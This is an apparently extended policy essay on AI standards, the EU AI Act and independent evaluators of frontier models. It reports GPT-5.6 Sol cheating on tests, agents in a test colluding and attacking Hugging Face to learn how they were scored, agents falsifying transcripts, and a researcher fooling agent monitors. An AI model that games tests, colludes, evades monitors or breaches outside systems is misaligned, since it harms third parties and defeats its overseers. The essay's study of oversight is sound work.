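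A company could satisfy either document and still release a dangerous model. Suppose two developers both hold a 42001 certificate. The first tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, finds that it can and withholds the model. The second uses a weaker test, records the risk as acceptable and releases an equally dangerous model. Both may pass the audit, because the auditor checks whether each company has a suitable procedure and follows it. An auditor might criticise the second company's test as inadequate, but the standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities or set a score at which a company must stop, and it doesn't require the auditor to test the model.

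An audit can still find real problems, such as a company where nobody has the authority to delay a launch. Management certificates also suit a technology that changes quickly. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought it might be better to certify organisations than language models, because a model's certificate could soon lose its value. A 42001 certificate is evidence of orderly management, but a customer judging a particular model would also need test results for that model.

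### Harmonised standards in Europe

European legislators gave AI standards a much larger role than either of these documents has. The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, places many of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, policing and border control. The Act describes what these providers must achieve but leaves much of the technical detail to standards.

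The EU has used this arrangement for other products since 1985. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard. Experts draft it and the public can comment. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can choose another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough.

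The committee responsible for drafting the AI standards was JTC 21, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had set up in June 2021. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its request on 22 May 2023, before the Act was final, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one in August 2025.

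The committee could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had considered 42001 for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It rejected the standard because its concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's. ISO's general standard on risk defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which for an organisation may include profit. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under ISO's definition, a bank that wrongly refused loans to a minority might see mainly a risk to its reputation, while under the Act's it would have to start with the harm to the people it refused.

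The Commission had also reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, with about a dozen officials, and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Some of the difficulty comes from AI itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared AI with more established sectors and concluded that precise standards are hard to write for such a new technology, especially for harms like discrimination and loss of privacy. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* goes further and argues that violations of fundamental rights depend so much on context that only a court can decide whether one has occurred. That is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a system respects people's rights, though a standard could still specify which groups a provider must test for unequal error rates.

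In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, denied that the EU was backing down and said that standards and guidelines had to be in place first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that made the change, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It delayed duties for uses such as hiring and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

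The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, arrived in October 2026, almost 41 months after the Commission's request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that implements it is presumed to conform with Article 17. The presumption does not cover the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy or human oversight. JTC 21 was still working on the other standards.

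Europe postponed binding rules because voluntary standards were late. The Act lets the Commission avoid this by writing its own "common specifications" to replace missing standards. In February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning to use this power but might issue guidance instead. That choice gave standards committees less reason to hurry, because the Commission would rather delay the law than write the missing rules itself. It also gave companies that want to put off regulation an incentive to slow the committees they sit on, although the Commission did not accuse anyone of stalling.

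On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming European standard-setting in general, with clearer deadlines and a larger role for other organisations. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that this would cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, which is still longer than the time between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and the proposal.

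### Who writes the European standards

The public cannot easily find out who is writing the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that it did not have the affiliations, because the committee's online platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert. In their code of conduct, CEN and CENELEC also tell participants not to reveal other participants' identities or affiliations when they use information from outside the official minutes.

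The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This doesn't answer the complaint, because an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a count of experts doesn't show how much work each of them does. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. The EU pays some groups to take part, with annual grants that average €1.37 million for consumer representatives and €366,000 for trade unions, but these grants cover all standards, not only those for AI.

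The two sides also disagree about the law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the ones a campaign group had requested. The Commission argues that these rulings do not require open drafting, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it. That reading may be correct, but a finished standard reveals little about which interests shaped it or which stricter options the committee discarded. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

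### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI. The Act places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. No standards could have been ready by then, and the Commission had still not requested any in October 2026. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice to be used until standards exist. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

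The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to chair four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. The chairs published three drafts and a final text, and did not need formal consensus among the participants. Work began at the end of September 2024 and finished on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The drafting took less than a quarter of the time Europe needed for its first harmonised AI standard.

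This quicker process also drew allegations of conflicts of interest. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory was preparing a complaint about consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk" if their training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework and assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. It must also report serious incidents and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept.

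By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show that it complies by some other means.

Signing the code of practice gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. But the European Parliament's research service notes that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity.

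Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers where these prove insufficient. This resembles the private pressure that INPO put on Peach Bottom, but the AI Office can impose the penalty itself.

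The Commission has put off standards for general-purpose models because it wants to test the code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. This would let it drop useless requirements before a committee spends years turning them into a standard. Meanwhile, companies have to rely on the code, which the Commission may interpret more strictly than they expected.

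### Fifty interviews with standards experts

In a June 2025 study, Roberts and Ziosi asked which parts of AI governance the traditional standards bodies are suited to. They interviewed 50 experts about one example, the fairness of large language models. People who write standards have an interest in writing more of them, and one interviewee joked that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". Roberts and Ziosi therefore also spoke to people in rival consortia, and to people in government and companies who have to use the standards.

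The interviewees generally thought well of the bodies, citing their strong reputations, robust procedures, broad international membership and record of influential standards. They also named several weaknesses.

Few companies were adopting the international AI standards, although some had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. Industry consortia and government institutes were also publishing benchmarks and guidance on the same subjects, and people felt overwhelmed by the number of options.

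Technical committees also had little experience with moral disagreement. American employers, for example, often check for discrimination with the "four-fifths rule", which flags a hiring process if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If a company hires 50 per cent of its male applicants and 38 per cent of its female applicants, the women's rate is 76 per cent of the men's, so the rule flags the process. One interviewee said that a system built to this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. Engineers can measure the hiring rates, but they can't use those measurements to decide which country's idea of fairness to adopt.

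Participation was uneven too. Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries often lacked the time and money to take part. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Each country has one vote at ISO and the IEC, but some interviewees said that large technology companies could place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes. Attempts to include more people also had a drawback, because newcomers sometimes reopened questions that a group had nearly settled.

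The last weakness was slowness, as SC 42's standards on bias show. A 2024 specification sets out ways to measure and treat unwanted bias but doesn't focus on language models. Many established methods suit systems that sort people into groups, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject, but are much harder to apply to a chatbot that can write about anyone in any context.

Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the traditional bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems and general management practices, while faster organisations handle "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the newest models. An ISO standard might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release, record the results and have a senior manager approve the decision. A faster organisation could write a more detailed specification that sets out the tasks,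 the tools the model may use and how to score its answers, and could revise it within weeks.

The evidence for this division of labour is uneven. Roberts and Ziosi do not count how many interviewees held each view, and they caution that a single case cannot represent the field. Fairness is unusually contested. Countries disagree far less about whether a model should help someone build a biological weapon, so the interviewees' doubts about values matter less for catastrophic risks. Their doubts about speed probably matter more, because methods for testing these risks are newer than methods for testing bias.

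### When to standardise

Cihon wanted developers to engage early, whereas Roberts and Ziosi want the formal bodies to wait until a subject has settled. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can join a committee years before it fixes any particular test. The committee needs a member who can argue that a proposed test is out of date. If the developers with the most relevant knowledge stay away, other companies and consultants will write the general rules, which legislators may later rely on.

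The Commission requested standards more than a year before it published the Act, but still had to postpone the law. This weakens the best argument for an early start, which is that general rules take years to write and governments may need them suddenly. The one harmonised standard the Commission had by the autumn of 2026 concerns quality management, a field with decades of settled practice. That fits Roberts and Ziosi's view of what formal bodies do well, but it also shows that these bodies may offer little protection against new dangers while standards are being written.

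Government safety institutes could help fill this gap. UK AISI and CAISI test frontier models, so they learn early which methods work. Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies use the institutes' specifications to fill in the technical details of general standards, but they found that links between the two are weak. Some links do exist already. NIST is piloting a scheme in which it gathers comments, writes a preliminary "zero draft" and passes it to a standards committee. ISO and the IEC can also approve a specification that an outside organisation has already written. This is faster than starting afresh, but it leaves less time for scrutiny and makes it easier for a company to capture the process.

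If a standard refers to a fixed version of an institute's test, the test may be out of date within months. If it refers to whatever version is current, the institute can change what companies must do without a vote by the countries that approved the standard. Some of those countries may also distrust a test that another government developed partly in secret, as happened when the NSA offered its encryption methods to ISO. A reasonable compromise would let the institute update the tasks and scoring but require a vote on any change to the level of risk a company may accept.

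### Company frameworks and older risk standards

The largest developers wrote their own safety frameworks without waiting for a standards committee. These frameworks typically name a few catastrophic risks, set capability thresholds and commit the developer to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management, including one for medical devices. It shows that many of the gaps in the frameworks are in areas where other industries have long had rules.

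One gap is in how companies find risks. The standards describe a systematic search for anything that could reasonably go wrong, including a record of what the organisation doesn't know. The frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company could follow its framework carefully and still miss a danger that isn't on the list. Meta's framework was a partial exception, because it described workshops with outside experts to look for new threats.

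The thresholds are another weak point. Aviation engineers must show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies usually describe a frightening scenario in words, and rarely explain why they chose a particular threshold or how likely a catastrophe would be once a model reached it. A reader therefore can't tell whether a company's highest level for biological weapons represents the same danger as its highest level for automated AI research.

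A company cannot calculate risk from a test score alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A new model raises that chance to 1 in 100, which adds 0.09 successful attacks a year, or about one every 11 years. If the company's safeguards keep nine in ten of these people from getting any help, the added risk falls to one attack in about 110 years. A capability test might help to estimate the 1 in 100 figure, but the company would also need to estimate how many people will try, how likely they are to succeed without the model and how well the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks generally leave unclear how to get from test results to likelihood and severity.

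The companies can fairly reply that nobody knows these numbers. Aircraft engineers have component tests and a long record of flights and accidents, whereas an AI company would be guessing how many people will attempt something rare. A precise figure could also give false confidence. But a company already makes a rough guess when it decides a model is safe enough to release. If it published that guess as a range, with its reasons, outsiders could challenge the assumptions that matter most.

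The older standards also require companies to look at the risk that remains after they add safeguards. Microsoft's framework compared the risk before and after, but this was uncommon. Ziosi and colleagues worked from published documents, so some companies may have done more internally than they disclosed.

In other respects the companies were ahead of the general risk standards. Some of their frameworks used a quick test to decide when a model needed a deeper one. Several provided for outside experts or evaluators, and Google tested models together with software that users might later attach to them. The standards say little or nothing about these practices, so a committee writing a standard for frontier AI could adopt them from the companies.

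The EU's code of practice has already turned at least one of the older rules into a commitment for the companies that sign it. Risk standards tell an organisation to give its risk managers enough resources, which most of the company frameworks left vague or did not address. Under the code, signatories must name the people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking their risks, and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The AI Office can ask a company for evidence of this without first settling how to measure whether its model is dangerous.

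## Organisations that test and assess frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

To find out whether a new AI model is dangerous, a regulator needs someone who can test it. Before 2023, nearly everyone with the skill and access to do so worked for a developer. Since then, governments, donors and developers have set up organisations that test models, pass on warnings or write assessment criteria.

| Organisation | Start | Legal form | Who pays | Access to unreleased models |
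|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | November 2023 | Part of a UK government department | Taxpayers | By agreement with developers |
| CAISI | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | Centre within NIST | Taxpayers | By agreement with developers |
| METR | December 2023, as an independent body | Non-profit | Donors | By agreement with developers |
| AVERI | January 2026 | Non-profit | Donors | None; it studies how to audit |
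| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Non-profit industry association | Member companies | None of its own |
| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | Linux Foundation project | Member companies | None; it maintains shared software |
| Appia Foundation | June 2026 | Linux Foundation project | Member companies | None; it writes specifications |

UK AISI, CAISI and METR have all had to negotiate for access. A developer that turned them away would lose some goodwill, whereas a nuclear utility that shut out INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

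### Government testers

The British government launched its institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and by 2025 it had about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart started with much less, up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. The American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, and the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

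Government testers have no product to sell, and they can consult colleagues who have secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company's work with the two institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. OpenAI benefits from looking cooperative, so this claim is weaker evidence than a test result would be.

In 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a weakness in the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI was unable to test the final version properly, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

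UK AISI's test did some good, because OpenAI might otherwise have launched GPT-5.5 with the weakness intact. But OpenAI could launch the model without a second test, whereas a manufacturer whose product failed at Underwriters Laboratories had to have it tested again before using the label.

### How METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit in California. METR studies what AI systems can do over long periods without human help, and whether they might escape their developers' control. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organisation accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months.

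In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The work began with a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing anything about it.

OpenAI then gave METR two versions of the model, the final one and a "railfree" one that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. A tester needs both because a model with safeguards may refuse a task it could perform, and the tester might mistake the refusal for inability. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding software and answered questions about its safety claims.

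The next stage was elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model with poor tools or confusing instructions will look less capable than it is. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a program that let it run commands, see the results and try again. It gave the model software tasks that take skilled people known amounts of time. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completed most two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and few thirty-hour tasks would have a time horizon of eight hours.

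METR also had to check whether GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded without cheating. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that METR would later run on its answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same program.

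The result depended on how METR treated these attempts. When it counted them as failures, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest and most informative tasks then had no data.

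Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test instead of doing the work the test was meant to measure. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the highest danger level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Although METR was an independent evaluator, it based this main conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

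METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed incidents of cheating and concealment by the model and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. However, a model that was good at hiding its worst behaviour could leave the same record of poorly hidden incidents. METR acknowledged that later models might learn to evade detection, and that a test before release could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

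OpenAI reviewed the text of METR's evaluation before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential material, and reported that it had changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

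### Looking beyond a single release

A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess this internal use. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and answered questions about how its staff used and monitored them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to find and shut down. It expected this to change within months as models improved.

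Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and tried to defeat the software that monitors its agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recounts that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that monitoring the researcher's private notes as well would have exposed the plan almost immediately. Current models need to write out their reasoning to do difficult work, so METR thought they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

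The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, but they could remove non-public information about themselves or leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. Readers know only that four companies finished. In a future round, a company with something alarming to hide could drop out, and readers would not be able to tell that it had ever joined.

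METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for challenging their redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. INPO, by contrast, owed much of its influence to comparing plants in front of their chief executives.

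METR criticises the companies in public. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion (METR, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much greater access. This suggests that developers don't always punish evaluators for candour, though one case isn't enough to show that candour is safe for an evaluator.

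### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. Errors in the test made some tasks impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

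METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs why the agents attacked Hugging Face. An agent passed a task by producing a secret code, and within hours the group had worked out how to generate these codes without breaking into anything. But the agents believed that OpenAI's scoring system would also read their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way. Their main aim in the attack was to find clues about how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check they were trying to defeat.

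Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

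The evidence was not entirely reliable, because some agents had learned to disguise the commands they ran, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records when it investigates an air crash, and the airline can't tell it which parts to examine. OpenAI, by contrast, set the dates that METR could study. Related incidents during training were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had contained more than a hundred. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

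The investigation gave the public a detailed account of what the agents did, and METR found a motive that nobody could have inferred from the damage alone. The investigation did not assess why OpenAI took so long to stop the attack or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. Without an independent account of what OpenAI's staff did, outsiders can't analyse the attack the way CAST analysed air crashes.

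A month earlier, METR had described what a fuller inquiry would need, including the ability to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents, The Decoder reported. A court might compel a company to provide some of this, but a lawsuit also gives the company reason to say as little as possible. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

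### When the test causes the accident

Tests that involve outside organisations have also gone wrong. To learn how much damage a model could do, an evaluator may remove the controls that normally stop it from writing malicious software. If the evaluator then sets up the test incorrectly, the model may be able to reach real computers while treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured cybersecurity tests had led to breaches of this kind.

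Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models and briefly paused some internal tests. It strengthened the systems on which the tests run and set new conditions for outside organisations that do high-risk work, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The outside testing has since resumed.

Ordinary criminals also target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to the account it used to access public models, and that others had later probed its systems. It believed nobody had reached sensitive information. An initial search found no sign that agents had hacked third parties during METR's own evaluations.

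These episodes give developers a legitimate reason to be careful about which evaluators they admit, but a developer that dislikes scrutiny could also use them as an excuse to refuse access. Shared security requirements for evaluators would make this harder, because a developer would have to explain why it had refused an organisation that met them.

### Employee-level access

In a September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic promised to do so, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

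Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how the company designs its models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but it can't veto publication. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

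METR is the only evaluator with access like an employee's at Anthropic. A middle tier of evaluators has less access but can publish without the company's permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gets less information than that tier, does narrower reviews, and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, where government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and predicted that they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with documents. Six is not absurd by nuclear industry standards, since INPO had roughly six employees for each site, but its inspectors dealt with plants that were similar to one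 another and changed slowly. A better objection to the banking comparison is that banks, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask their examiners to leave.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

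The assessors can see sensitive material, including source code and training data, where OpenAI agrees that their work requires it, but their access is much narrower than an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an engagement of only six weeks. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

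NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which HeadTopics republished, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, where employees might discuss problems nobody had thought to mention to an outsider. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

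Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Judging by the terms so far, he is right. An assessor with a fixed question and a list of approved contacts can check OpenAI's existing claims, but is less likely to find a danger that OpenAI has overlooked. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely done what it promised with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started a more limited arrangement with four.

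### Warnings, audits and shared specifications

If someone finds a phrase that makes several companies' models ignore their safeguards, all the companies need to know quickly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

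Companies share information most easily when the danger comes from outside, such as a criminal group that moves from one company's model to another's. A company that discovers an embarrassing flaw in its own model has less reason to tell its rivals. Pilots were similarly reluctant to report problems before ASRS offered them protection. The Forum's members exchange information in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how often they use the agreement or whether it has prevented any harm.

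AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on what a trustworthy audit would involve but does not audit companies itself. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it with about $7.5 million from donors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper Brundage led, proposes levels of assurance that depend on how much an auditor can see and verify. Such a scale could help the public distinguish METR's access at Anthropic from a six-week review of a few tests at another company, though both companies describe their evaluators as embedded.

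The Appia Foundation aims to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, announced it on 17 June 2026 under its Joint Development Foundation, which provides a legal structure for groups that write specifications. The thirteen initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and industrial companies such as Siemens (Linux Foundation, 2026). The announcement did not give a budget.

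Appia plans to let companies reuse evidence. Suppose a small company builds a program on a large developer's model and sells it to a hospital to summarise medical records. The developer would show once that the model meets the relevant criteria, and the small company would need to test only what it had added. This would reduce the cost of assessment, and the shared evidence might also help insurers. Armilla AI, an Appia member that works on AI insurance, expects common criteria to help underwriters price AI risks.

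Evidence about a model can mislead once someone changes how the model works. A model that is harmless when it only answers questions may be dangerous when a customer lets it run commands on a network. OpenAI, summarising its own guidance, says an evaluation should disclose which system the testers examined, what tools it had and how they tried to bring out its abilities. Appia's specifications will need to state which changes invalidate earlier evidence, or a certificate for the model could hide the risks of the finished product.

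OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation to look after shared software for AI agents. This includes the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to connect to other programs and data. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members, including JPMorgan Chase and Huawei. It had already released an official extension to the protocol that lets programs display interactive controls within an AI application.

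This is a compatibility problem like that of the image-labelling formats, so the foundation's popularity isn't evidence that the same companies would accept a costly safety test. Its work could increase some risks, since a common protocol makes it easier to give an agent access to more systems. It could also reduce risks if the foundation built secure permissions into the shared software.

### What each source of support costs

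Public funding makes a tester independent of the companies it assesses but dependent on politicians. In 2026, the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. Kahn reported that it then replaced him because of his time at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, first reported on 20 July that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months.

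The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure, according to Quartz (2026). Kahn wrote that CAISI was believed to have lost influence in a struggle between agencies over AI policy. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as acting head. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks.

The changes at CAISI could weaken it, although nobody has shown that politicians altered any of its test results, and Fall may have had ordinary reasons for leaving. Developers are less likely to share secrets with an office whose leadership and purpose may soon change, and experienced researchers may be reluctant to join it. Burns's removal also makes recruitment harder, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked for one of a few developers. An industry body such as SAFA, whose work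 might overlap with CAISI's, could more easily displace a centre without a settled leader.

Relying on donations lets METR avoid political control and fees from developers, but it must keep its donors interested. Donors who fund research on catastrophic risk may be more excited by alarming results, so one could reasonably worry that METR exaggerates. Its reports provide some evidence against this. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and that internal agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment.

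Company fees are a steadier source of income for bodies that write specifications. But Appia's members include developers whose models it may help others assess, and those developers could favour criteria they already meet. Underwriters Laboratories needed insurers to trust its label, and Appia would face a similar check if insurers or large customers refused evidence they considered too weak.

Evaluators also rely on the reputation of their staff. A developer that excluded a respected researcher would have to explain the decision to journalists and its own employees. But that researcher might hope to work for the developer later, which would create a conflict of interest. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which reduce this problem but also shrink an already small pool of experts.

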